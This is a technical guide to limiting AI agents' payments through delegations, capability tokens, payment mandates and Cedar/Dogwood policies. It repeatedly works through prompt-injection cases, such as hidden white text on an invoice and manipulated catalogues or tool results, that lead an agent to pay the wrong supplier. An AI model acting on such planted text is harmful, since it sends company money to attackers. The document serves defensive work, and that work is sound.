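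The minimum is therefore the most important number in the order, and the planner often proposes it. If the going rate gives 490 euros and a deceived planner sets the minimum at 300, the company could lose up to 190 euros, and the order would still pass every check in the settlement contract. An authorizer should compare the minimum with a price from an independent source before anyone signs. In this case, it could refuse any minimum below 485 euros.

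To fund an order, a user ordinarily gives the settlement contract a standing approval to take tokens and then signs the order separately. A faulty or malicious contract could use that approval at any time. Ethereum's *EIP-7683*, the April 2024 draft of a standard for orders between blockchains, describes a safer method. With a contract called Permit2, one signature covers both the transfer and the order's terms, so the transfer depends on the order.

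### What the order standard covers

In that first draft, the user signed a common set of fields: the settlement contract, the user's address, a nonce, the starting network, deadlines for opening and filling the order, and a block of free-form data. Each trading system encoded the tokens, amounts and destination in its own way within the free-form data. An authorizer could read any order's deadline but needed separate code for each system to find the minimum amount.

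Solvers had the same difficulty. *ERC-7683 Redux*, a proposal by developers of several order systems, attributes much of the draft's low adoption to it. The rewritten standard, Ethereum's *ERC-7683*, no longer defines what users sign. Each system instead publishes a resolver, a contract that translates its orders into a common list of steps, payments and assumptions for solvers.

The rewritten standard mainly protects solvers. A resolver must guarantee that a solver that follows the steps is paid, as long as any assumptions the resolver lists for the solver to check hold true. The standard does not guarantee the user a good price, and it leaves the safety of settlement to each system. An authorizer can still use a resolver, because the common format lets it simulate an order and examine the results without special code for each system, but it would have to trust the resolver's translation.

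Eco's *ERC-7683*, the documentation for a working order system, describes a signed nonce that, despite its name, is not a separate counter against replays. Someone can reopen an active order, which triggers a second "open" notice but does not take the user's money again. A monitoring program that counted these notices would count the order twice, so Eco tells developers to count order identifiers instead.

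When an order spans two blockchains, a contract on one cannot directly verify a payment on the other. ERC-7683 does not specify how the payment is reported to the first chain. Reactive Network's *Intents, Solvers, and Borrowed Certainty* contrasts two working systems. Across accepts a report of the payment unless someone successfully disputes it, and UniswapX relies on signed statements from outside the chain. If the report is wrong, the settlement contract can release the company's dollars for euros that never arrived.

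In most trades, a solver that fills an order badly risks only its own money. In the discussion of *ERC-7683 Redux*, a developer of the privacy service Shinobi.cash described an exception. The service accepts deposits from another chain and labels them by their source. An attacker acting as both user and solver could fill the order with funds from somewhere else and never complete settlement on the source chain. The service would have accepted the funds under a false label before settlement failed. The developer wants proof that the original funds are locked before the destination acts. More generally, an authorizer should make its check before any irreversible effect.

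Solvers also have power over which orders succeed. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Update 003* (2025) warns that relying on them can allow censorship and expose users' private information. If every solver ignores the company's order, the company keeps its dollars but has no euros to pay the invoice on Friday.

### Requesting a session key's permissions

The company now has its euros and wants the agent to pay Northwind without giving it the main key. The company can use a session key, a temporary signing key that its account accepts only for limited actions and a limited time. *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, from the maker of the widely used MetaMask wallet, describes a session account that serves only to request and use permissions and holds no tokens. The agent can sign with this account's key because the company's account enforces the limits.

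*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for an app or agent to request permission from a wallet. The request identifies the network, the session account, the type of permission and its limits, along with rules such as an expiry date. The wallet shows the request to the user, who approves or rejects it and may also be able to change the limits.

The permission granted can differ from the one the agent requested. In one of the draft's examples, an app requests an allowance of 500 million units with an expiry date and does not allow any adjustment. The example response grants 65,536 times as much, with no expiry date. The mismatch is probably an editing mistake, but the draft states that the two may differ. It also defines "attenuate" as "reduce or increase", although in computer security attenuation only reduces authority. An authorizer should therefore compare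 the granted permission, not the requested one, with the clerk's instruction.

MetaMask offers ready-made permissions of this kind. Its *Advanced Permissions reference* lists a fixed allowance, an allowance that renews each period, and one that grows every second. Each has fields for the token, the amounts and the timing, but none for the payee. A permission to spend 480 euros would stop a payment of 9,800, but it would let the agent send 480 to anyone. Each permission can also include a "justification" for the user to read, which the contract does not enforce.

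### The invoice as a delegation

A developer can set tighter limits with a delegation, a signed grant of authority from one account to another. Ethereum's *ERC-7710* standardizes how the recipient uses one. The recipient submits the delegation and the proposed call to a contract called a delegation manager. If the delegation is valid, the manager triggers the call from the granting account. Calls submitted together either all succeed or all fail.

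ERC-7710 leaves the limits themselves to each implementation. In MetaMask's version, every limit is a caveat with its own small contract, an enforcer, that checks the call. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* includes enough of them to express the payment to Northwind, assuming a euro stablecoin that divides each euro into a million units:

| Limit | Caveat | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | `allowedTargets` | The euro stablecoin |
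| Operation | `allowedMethods` | `transfer(address,uint256)` |
| Payee | `allowedCalldata` | Northwind's address, starting at byte 4 of the call |
| Cap and period | `erc20PeriodTransfer` | 480,000,000 units every seven days from 8 December 2026 |
| Expiry | `timestamp` | The end of Friday 11 December |
| Number of payments | `limitedCalls` | 1 |

The payee limit works because a token transfer has a fixed layout. The first four bytes identify the operation, the next 32 hold the recipient's address and the last 32 hold the amount. Here are the relevant parts of two calls that the agent might make on Wednesday:

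| Bytes | Payment to Northwind | Payment caused by the white text |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | `transfer` | `transfer` |
| 4–35 | Northwind's address | Another supplier's address |
| 36–67 | 480,000,000 | 9,800,000,000 |

For the correct payment, the session key signs a UserOperation for the session account to use the delegation. Dynamic's *EIP-7710 MetaMask delegation* combines the two standards this way. The EntryPoint validates the operation and calls the session account, which calls the delegation manager. The manager checks the company's signature on the delegation and runs the enforcers. The payment meets all six limits, so the company's account calls the stablecoin contract and Northwind receives 480 euros.

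The wrong payment also passes the EntryPoint's validation, because the session key signed it correctly. The delegation manager then runs the enforcers, and the payee check fails at byte 4. The amount is also above the cap, but according to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, any one failed check cancels the whole attempt and leaves none of its changes on the ledger. The other supplier receives no money, and the attempt does not use up the one permitted payment.

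The refusal still incurs a network fee, because it happens during execution, after the session account or a sponsor has committed to pay. A planner that kept making bad proposals could waste money on fees without breaking a limit. ERC-7710 recommends simulating each call first, which would catch this call before submission. The contract must still make the final check, since the delegation could expire or the company could revoke it after the simulation.

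### Choosing how tight to make it

The six caveats cap the amount without fixing it, so the agent can send 470.40 euros to take Northwind's early-payment discount. It can also send one cent by mistake, which would use up the only permitted payment and leave the invoice unpaid. MetaMask's `exactExecution` caveat prevents this mistake by fixing the whole call, including the amount, but it would also wrongly refuse the discounted payment.

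The seven-day period has no effect on a single invoice, because the delegation expires on Friday. It matters for a regular bill, because each new period restores the full amount and any unused allowance lapses. If the same delegation had no call limit and expired in 52 weeks, it would allow 480 euros every week, or 24,960 in total.

Tight delegations are also harder to approve than the ready-made permissions. Most users can't read a raw delegation, and one without caveats could give an app control of the whole wallet. MetaMask's browser extension therefore doesn't let users sign raw delegations, only approve permissions that it can display clearly. These ready-made permissions don't fix the payee, so a company that wants to do so must build its own signing process. That process needs a trustworthy display, because a user can sign a harmful grant that looks harmless on screen.

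Dynamic, which provides wallet software to developers, warns that unrestricted delegations are only for trusted settings and gives "agent wallets you control" as an example. This is poor advice when a language model directs the wallet, because the model is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Wallet makers already offer these permissions for AI agents. TokenPocket's *EIP-7715 account with permissions* describes an agent that asks to collect up to 10 dollar-pegged stablecoins a month for a subscription. Once the user approves, the agent collects the money while the user is offline. TokenPocket still lists support for several large networks, including Base and Optimism, as "coming soon". *Supported Advanced Permissions*, from MetaMask, records that the MetaMask extension has supported periodic token permissions since version 13.23.0. The extension accepts requests from agents as well as apps. The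 underlying standards, ERC-7715 and ERC-7710, were both still drafts in 2026 and could change.

### What a contract cannot check

A contract can read only the ledger and the data that someone submits to it. It can confirm that a payment is for 480 euros, goes to Northwind's address and arrives before Friday ends. It cannot read the clerk's message or the company's accounts, which are stored elsewhere. If a colleague has already paid invoice 1042 by bank transfer, the contract will approve a second payment, because `limitedCalls` counts only payments under this delegation. A person or program could copy the invoice's status onto the ledger, but the contract would then depend on that source to keep the status correct.

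The same problem affects a withdrawn request. If the clerk cancels the payment on Wednesday, the delegation remains valid until the company revokes it. One way to revoke it is MetaMask's `nonce` caveat, which lets the company cancel earlier delegations by increasing a counter. The agent can still pay until the network processes the change. An authorizer outside the blockchain could read the cancellation immediately, so a company would benefit from putting one in front of the session key and using the contract's limits as a second barrier.

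A permitted operation can also do more than its name suggests. The four bytes that identify `transfer(address,uint256)` come from the operation's name and input types, and any contract can attach different code to them. `allowedTargets` helps by limiting which contracts the agent can call, but the owners of some contracts can replace the code after the company signs, changing what the permitted operation does.

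MetaMask's `erc20BalanceChange` caveat partly solves this by checking a call's effect instead of its contents. The company could require that Northwind's balance rise by at least 480 euros, or that its own fall by no more than 480. If the stablecoin contract took 500, the second check would cancel the payment. But the caveat checks only the balances the company named. If the call also gave a stranger permission to take tokens later, that permission wouldn't immediately change any balance, so the check would still pass.

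Checking data at fixed positions is unreliable when a call includes values that vary in length, such as a list of payees or a written message, because the data being checked can move. MetaMask strongly recommends using `allowedCalldata` only for fixed-length values and calls its use on variable-length ones "tedious and error-prone". A developer who wants to approve a batch of 30 supplier payments would do better to fix the complete batch in advance or split it into 30 simple transfers that the enforcers can check one at a time.

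## How do capability tokens and payment mandates carry their own limits?

Most companies pay suppliers through a bank, which has no smart contract to enforce a delegation. A bank can enforce similar limits with a capability token, a credential that carries the right to make certain payments and the restrictions on that right.

With a capability token, the bank reads the limits from the token, and the holder doesn't have to be on any list. Hardy's capabilities for files worked the same way. The more familiar method is to look up who is asking, as with Anderson's matrix of permissions. With that method, someone who wanted to narrow the invoice agent's entry to one invoice would have to edit the bank's list before the payment and restore it afterwards.

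The drawback is that a thief can use a stolen token. Websites already accept this risk with cookies, which often give full access to an account. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a token that works like a cookie but includes caveats, like those in a MetaMask delegation.

### Building a macaroon

Suppose the bank issues the company a macaroon for paying suppliers. The bank gives the macaroon a public identifier, *n*, and keeps a secret root key, *K*. It then computes an HMAC, a digest that depends on both the data and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly compute the right HMAC without the key, or work out the key from the HMAC.

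The first signature is the HMAC of the identifier under the root key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

Each caveat *c*<sub>i</sub> then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in order and only the last signature. That signature is all a holder needs to add another caveat, so the company's authorizer can narrow the bank's token to invoice 1042 without contacting the bank:

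| Added by | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Identifier *n* | *s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *n*) |
| Bank | Payee is a listed supplier | *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, text) |
| Bank | Amount is at most 10,000 euros | *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, text) |
| Authorizer | Payee is supplier 217, Northwind Trading | *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, text) |
| Authorizer | Amount is 480 euros | *s*<sub>4</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>3</sub>, text) |
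| Authorizer | Time is before the end of Friday 11 December | *s*<sub>5</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>4</sub>, text) |

The agent receives all six lines of text but only *s*<sub>5</sub>. When it asks for a payment, the bank starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*<sub>5</sub>. It then checks every caveat against the payment. A deceived planner could try to loosen the token in several ways:

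- If it changes 480 to 4,800 in the text, the bank's recomputed signature no longer matches.
- If it deletes the deadline, it needs *s*<sub>4</sub> as the new last signature, and it can't work that out from *s*<sub>5</sub>.
- If it adds "Amount is 4,800 euros", it can compute a valid *s*<sub>6</sub>. But every caveat must hold and no amount equals both figures, so the new token permits nothing.

This works only if the agent never sees the broader token that ends in *s*<sub>2</sub>, because anyone with a copy of that token can ignore the later caveats. The caveats would also all still be true for a second payment of 480 euros on Thursday, so to prevent one, the bank must keep a record of payments already made.

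### Conditions that another service confirms

Like a smart contract, the bank can check an amount or a deadline but not whether invoice 1042 is still unpaid or the clerk has cancelled the request. Birgisson and colleagues address this with third-party caveats, which require fresh proof from another service. The authorizer could require such proof from the company's ledger:

1. The authorizer chooses a new random key. It encrypts this key for the ledger, along with the condition "invoice 1042 is unpaid and the request stands". It also encrypts the key under *s*<sub>5</sub>, which the bank can recompute. Both encrypted messages go into the caveat.
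2. Just before paying, the agent sends the first message to the ledger. If the condition is true, the ledger returns a small macaroon built from the new key, with its own expiry time of, say, one minute.
3. The agent's software ties this proof to the main token by hashing their signatures together, so that a dishonest service that receives the proof can't use it with a different token.
4. The bank decrypts the new key from the second message and uses it to verify the proof.

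If the clerk cancels on Wednesday, the ledger stops issuing proofs, and the agent can't pay once the last one expires. The bank needs no connection to the ledger and doesn't learn what condition the ledger checked, but the company must trust the ledger's answer. The encryption must also reveal any tampering. Birgisson and colleagues credit this requirement to the security proofs in López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013).

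### Tokens that others can check

Only the bank can verify its macaroons. Verification requires *K*, which the bank can't safely share with Northwind or an outside auditor because anyone with *K* could create a macaroon with any limits. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons' only real advantages over older public-key credentials are efficiency and ease of adoption.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the secret key with digital signatures. The issuer signs the first block of limits, and the token carries a temporary private key for signing the next one. A holder who adds a block signs it with that key and replaces the key with a new one. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the token. UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) also uses public keys, but each grant names its recipient's key, and the recipient must sign any request or further grant. A thief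 therefore can't use a copied UCAN token without the recipient's private key.

Many online services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act in a user's account without the user's password. An OAuth token traditionally carries a scope such as "payments", which covers 4,800 euros as well as 480. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), replaces this word with a typed description of the transaction. For the invoice, the type would be a payment, and the fields would contain the amount, 480 euros, along with Northwind's name and account and the reference 1042. The type determines which fields are valid, and the authorization server must reject unknown types. The app writes the description, so a deceived planner could request 4,800 euros, and someone would have to notice the wrong amount before approving the request.

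| Token | Who can verify it | How a holder narrows it | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The issuing service | Adds a caveat | The token and any required proofs |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Adds a signed block | The token |
| UCAN | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Signs a narrower grant | The token and the recipient's private key |
| OAuth token with a typed description | The service, sometimes by asking the authorization server | Asks the server for a new token | The token, unless the server tied it to a key |

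OAuth is awkward when agents pass work to one another, because they have to ask for new tokens. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) give the example of a coding agent that would need several nested tokens to hand a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. They also object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, and that agents take actions nobody listed in advance. The second objection doesn't affect the invoice, since a payment has known fields, but it is serious for a request such as "sort out the Northwind account". They propose storing each delegation in a central graph, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checking it at every request. A macaroon can also carry a short expiry, but nobody can cancel it early unless it already contains a condition for that purpose.

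### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the invoice agent finds the bill and a separate payment agent pays it. The bank needs evidence that authority passed from the clerk to the invoice agent and then to the payment agent. The Agent Identity Protocol, a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), divides this evidence into three parts. A Credential Token identifies the agent, a Principal Token records the chain of delegation from a named person, and a Capability Manifest lists what the agent may do. The draft argues for a separate identity layer on the grounds that the subject field in an OAuth token can't properly identify an agent that acts for someone else.

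The chain matters because a token can be valid at each step without showing that anyone authorized the whole sequence. ZTIP, another draft submitted to the IETF (2026), points out that an ordinary access token shows only that the receiving service trusted the party immediately before it. The bank might trust the payment agent and still have no evidence that the clerk asked for anything.

*Agentic JWT* (2025) adds a check on the agent itself. Its tokens include a digest of the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, so a payment agent with altered instructions would no longer match its token. But the digest wouldn't detect the white text on Northwind's invoice if the agent read it later as part of its ordinary input.

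None of these chains determines the right limits at the start. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS system matches a task to a scope by meaning, then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening that scope. If the matching step selects "pay any supplier" for the clerk's request, every later agent can receive a valid token that is far too broad.

### Mandates when the user is present

A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorized an agent to buy or pay. Google announced the best-known mandate system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes its first version, which had an Intent Mandate for the user's instruction and a Cart Mandate for the specific purchase. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which uses a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays.

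Suppose the clerk wants four office chairs from Northwind. If the clerk is present, the purchase works like this:

1. Northwind signs a checkout that lists four chairs at a total of 480 euros.
2. The shopping agent, which is the planner here, drafts both mandates. Each contains a digest of Northwind's checkout, so neither is valid for a different purchase.
3. A "trusted surface", which is an ordinary program with no AI model in it, shows the purchase to the clerk. When the clerk approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, the program signs both mandates.
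4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. Northwind checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

The signing key can belong to the clerk or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the provider, the signature shows that the provider vouches for the clerk's approval, and Northwind has to trust that the provider obtained it. AP2 therefore requires the provider to keep the key away from the agent.

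### Mandates when the user is away

If the chairs are out of stock, the clerk can approve limits in advance and leave. The trusted surface then signs "open" mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the chairs return, the agent signs "closed" mandates for the exact purchase. Northwind and the wallet receive both the open and closed versions that concern them:

| Clerk's limit | Open mandate | Who checks it |
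|---|---|---|
| Buy from Northwind | Checkout | Northwind |
| Four chairs, model H20 or H30 | Checkout | Northwind |
| Pay Northwind | Payment | Wallet and, if involved, the card network |
| At most 480 euros | Payment | Wallet and, if involved, the card network |
| Pay by Friday 11 December | Payment | Wallet and, if involved, the card network |

Ordinary code must make these checks, even if the merchant or wallet also uses an AI model, and it must refuse any limit it doesn't recognise. Four H20 chairs would pass, but three chairs would fail, as would four chairs and a lamp, because the quantities must match exactly. Northwind compares product identifiers, not descriptions, so the check is reliable only if its catalogue is accurate.

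Dividing the limits between the two mandates also has a commercial benefit. The 480-euro ceiling is in the payment mandate, so Northwind doesn't learn from the checkout mandate how much the clerk would pay. Northwind could still find out if it processes its own payments or if the agent reveals the figure while shopping.

AP2's limits are easy to misread because its units are inconsistent. It defines the amount limit in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. It specifies no unit for a budget across several purchases, and the example is 1000.00, although the payments counted towards that budget are in cents. If a wallet read the clerk's limit of 48,000 cents as euros, it would allow a hundred times too much.

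AP2 permits verifiers to reject a second purchase under the same open mandate but doesn't require them to. It makes the shopping agent responsible for avoiding overlapping purchases, even though it treats every agent as a potential attacker. As one remedy, it suggests letting the agent sign only through deterministic code that checks each closed mandate first, which would effectively make that code an authorizer.

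### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced a related system, co-developed with Google, on 5 March 2026. According to the draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), it has three layers of signed credentials:

| Layer | Who signs | Content | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity and device key | One year |
| 2, user present | User's device | The final purchase and payment | 15 minutes |
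| 2, user away | User's device | Limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only with the user away | Agent | The final payment for the card network and the final checkout for the merchant | 5 minutes |

The agent's two final records contain the same digest of the checkout, so the network and the merchant can confirm they are approving the same purchase.

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it. In practice they overlap, because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence and AP2 has its own rules for using them in disputes.

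Verifiable Intent's draft specification has verifiers check the amount, payee and merchant at the time of the purchase, so a network could refuse a charge of 4,800 euros before any money moved. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) undersells the system by describing it as proof after the fact, which helps to settle disputes but not to prevent bad purchases. The criticism is fairer for details that no machine checks. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, introduces the system by asking how to know that an agent does exactly what its user asked, and one of the examples is an item in the right size. But the specification treats size, colour, brand and product name as information only. A merchant can still enforce the size if each size has its own product identifier, as in one of AP2's examples, where the identifier of a gold sneaker includes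 the size.

Verifiable Intent also doesn't cover the circumstances of a purchase, such as whether a trading venue is open or an account contains enough money. Another draft submitted to the IETF proposes new limits based on these circumstances. Like a macaroon's third-party caveat, these limits require a verifier to have current facts that the purchase itself doesn't contain.

### A valid token for the wrong purchase

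Even with its limits built in, a token proves only that someone granted authority, not that a particular use of that authority serves the user's task. In ZTIP's example, an agent has a token for summarising email, and planted text makes it send the messages to an attacker. The token is still valid if its scope covers sending.

Narrower limits make this problem much smaller. The bank's original macaroon allowed 300 million combinations of payee and amount, while the authorizer's narrower macaroon allows only one. If the bank also has a fresh proof from the ledger, it can be fairly confident that a payment under the narrower macaroon is the one the clerk wants. But this depends on where the authorizer got the payee and amount. If it had taken them from the white text on the invoice, it would have built an equally valid macaroon for 9,800 euros to another supplier.

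With AP2, the equivalent mistake can happen before the user signs, because the planner drafts the mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how an agent works out what the user wants. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* goes too far in concluding that signed mandates directly answer the question of authenticity, which AP2 defines as whether a request accurately reflects what the user wants. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, describes how a manipulated catalogue or tool result can lead to a valid chain of mandates for a purchase the user didn't intend. It lists 48 threats and rates eight high in at least one way of deploying the protocol. These ratings are based on the specification and a purpose-built testbed, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed against real shops.

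AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and relies on the limits to cap the damage. In the chair example, a misleading product page could lead the planner to choose the H30 when the H20 would have been cheaper, but the clerk would still get four acceptable chairs for no more than 480 euros. If the clerk had approved "office furniture, up to 5,000 euros, any merchant", a fraudulent shop could take the full 5,000 euros and every signature would still be valid.

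## What can a policy language decide about a declared action?

A token or mandate carries the limits of one grant. The company also has rules that apply to every payment, such as the ceiling of 10,000 euros, and wants to change them in one place. With a policy language, it keeps these rules in a file separate from its payment software. Before each payment, the software calls the language's engine to check whether the rules allow it. The company could instead write the rules into the software, but Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cedar* that permission checks inside a program are easy to get wrong and that an auditor has to read the code to find them.

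Cedar is an open-source policy language that Amazon developed and uses in its cloud services. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action affects) and the context, which is a record of other facts such as the amount. Two policies are enough for invoice 1042:

```
// Policy 1: pay what the clerk asked for
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
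  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
)
when {
  context.cents <= 1000000 &&
  resource == context.task.payee &&
  context.cents == context.task.cents
};

// Policy 2: never pay an invoice twice
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource
)
when { context.alreadyPaid };
```

The authorizer's own software must supply the facts the planner could misstate. Here `context.task` points to the stored record of the clerk's request, task 1187, and `context.alreadyPaid` comes from the ledger.

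Cedar refuses by default. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. Here is how it would decide the correct payment and the one caused by the white text, which goes to another listed supplier:

| Test | 480 euros to Northwind | 9,800 euros to another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and action match Policy 1 | True | True |
| Supplier is on the approved list | True | True |
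| Amount is at most 1,000,000 cents | True (48,000) | True (980,000) |
| Payee matches task 1187 | True | False |
| Amount matches task 1187 | True | Not evaluated |
| Policy 1 (permit) | Matches | Does not match |
| Policy 2 (forbid), invoice unpaid | Does not match | Does not match |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

Without the last two conditions of Policy 1, Cedar would allow both payments. If a colleague pays the invoice by hand on Wednesday, both policies match the correct payment, and Cedar refuses it because a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". Cedar policies can't change data or run general loops, so every evaluation ends and the order of the policies makes no difference.

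Policy 2 can fail to block a second payment because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. If the ledger is offline and the software leaves out `alreadyPaid`, Policy 2 produces an error, and Policy 1 alone would allow the payment. Cedar has a validator that compares policies with a schema, a list of the expected fields and their types, but its guarantee depends on real requests also following the schema. It's safer to put `!context.alreadyPaid` ("not already paid") in Policy 1, where a missing fact leads to a refusal. Docker's *MCP policy reference*, for another product that uses Cedar to check agents' actions, also includes a sample "permit" for approving expenses that first tests whether the call contains an amount.

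### Comparing every possible request

Cedar's restrictions also let software reason about all possible requests at once. Suppose the company's "permit" policy has an exception for suppliers whose bank details changed recently, and someone edits it:

- Old version: `unless { resource.accountChanged }`
- New version: `unless { resource.accountChanged && context.cents > 500000 }`

The extra condition looks stricter, but it makes the exception narrower and so allows more payments. Let *M* stand for the rest of the policy, *C* for a changed account and *a* for the amount in cents. The old version allows *M* ∧ ¬*C*, and the new one allows *M* ∧ ¬(*C* ∧ *a* > 500,000). A request that only the new version allows must therefore satisfy:

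*M* ∧ *C* ∧ *a* ≤ 500,000

A payment of 480 euros to a changed account makes the formula true. Cedar's analysis tool builds this kind of formula automatically and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the solver finds such values, the tool presents them as a request that the two versions decide differently. A proof that none exist shows that the edit has allowed nothing new, without anyone having to test 300 million payments one by one.

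Cutler and colleagues report that their sample questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They also modelled Cedar in Lean and proved, among other things, that it refuses by default and that "forbid" overrides "permit". The proofs uncovered several bugs. The engine companies run is a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare it with the Lean model on many random inputs, so the evidence for the engine itself comes from testing.

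The same study compares Cedar with Rego, a popular policy language based on the logic language Datalog. Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster on three sample applications, though most of the researchers worked at Amazon. Speed hardly matters for an agent whose model may take seconds to propose one payment. A stronger argument for Cedar is that its policies can be analyzed automatically. Cutler and colleagues state that Cedar is the first authorization language with an exact translation into formulas that a solver can always decide.

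### AgentCore Policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells an authorizer built on Cedar as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the authorizer's full release in thirteen regions on 3 March. The authorizer sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When an agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always refuse.

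The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so to meet Anderson's requirements the company must still close every other route to the bank.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes facts by their source. In its example, an agent may apply a bulk discount only for a Platinum customer who orders at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the planner can't alter, but the quantity comes from the planner's own call. A policy can limit that quantity, but the limit doesn't show whether it is the quantity the customer wanted. For the invoice, the company would still have to supply the clerk's terms separately.

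An administrator can write rules in English, which the service converts to Cedar:

1. A language model translates the English into policies.
2. A program generates a schema from the tools' descriptions, and Cedar's validator checks that each policy refers only to real tools and fields.
3. The analysis tool looks for policies that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions.
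4. Any errors go back to the model, which tries again.

Step 3 would catch a refund policy for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", since nobody can be both, and a discount for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items. When the administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the service analyses them together. If one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers, the service reports that the first has no effect.

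### Valid policies with the wrong meaning

A policy can pass all these checks and still differ from what the administrator wanted. Mixed-up units are one cause, as with AP2's amounts. If the bank's tool takes euros and the administrator writes the limit in cents, `amount <= 1000000` allows a payment of a million euros. The policy is valid and satisfiable, so the analysis does not flag the error.

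AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that validation does not confirm that a policy means what its author intended. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three against one account. The service returns each policy beside its English sentence so a person can compare them.

Even a careful reader can miss where a policy gets its facts. In one of AWS's examples, a policy reads the order date from the planner's call and forbids refunds more than 90 days after that date. AWS promises that such refunds will always be refused, but a planner that gives last week's date can refund a two-year-old order if the amount is below the policy's $500 limit. The policy should take the date from the order record.

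### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar returns the same decision whenever it gets the same request and data. A limit of 10,000 euros per payment therefore doesn't stop three payments of 4,000, whether they are separate bills or one large payment split by the planner. Cedar alone also can't require the agent to read the ledger before paying, or cap the number of payments per hour. A developer can keep the necessary records elsewhere and pass the result to Cedar, as with `alreadyPaid` in Policy 2, but has to write and test new code for each rule.

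AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for such rules, in August 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood evaluates a condition using the agent's recorded actions and passes the result to Cedar as part of the context. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

Dogwood offers one way to bring the clerk's terms into AgentCore. Suppose the agent has a tool, `read_request`, that returns the payee and amount from a clerk's stored message:

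```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m
    AgentCore::Action::"read_request"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.payee: context.input.payee,
      output.cents: context.input.cents
    }
};
```

This policy allows a payment only if the tool returned the same payee and amount during the last five minutes. The payment of 9,800 euros would fail unless a clerk had asked for that exact payment.

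The protection this rule gives depends on the tool behind it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a similar example, in which an agent can transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier. This stops the agent from inventing an account number. But an attacker who is also a customer could plant text instructing the planner to look up the attacker's account first, and the transfer would then pass.

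### Requests, responses and sessions

Dogwood records a request event when the agent asks for an action and a response event when the action succeeds. Which event a rule counts matters when several actions run at once. InfoQ describes an example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive together under a cap of 5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no transfer has finished, while a rule that adds up requests reaches 6,000 at the third transfer and refuses it.

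One of AWS's sample policies appears to have this weakness. It is supposed to limit each approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval, but two transfers sent at the same moment would both pass. For the invoice, the company could instead count payment requests with the same invoice number and refuse the second. But this would also block a retry when the first payment failed for a technical reason.

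AWS's documentation also seems inconsistent about whether refused requests count. *Authoring temporal policies* describes a request event as recorded "for each authorized request", while AWS's guide to writing rules in English counts refused attempts as well. Suppose the company caps payments at 10,000 euros in 12 hours and the authorizer refuses the deceived planner's payment of 9,800. If that attempt counts, the correct payment of 480 euros brings the total to 10,280, and the authorizer refuses it too. A developer should test whether refused requests count before relying on a cap.

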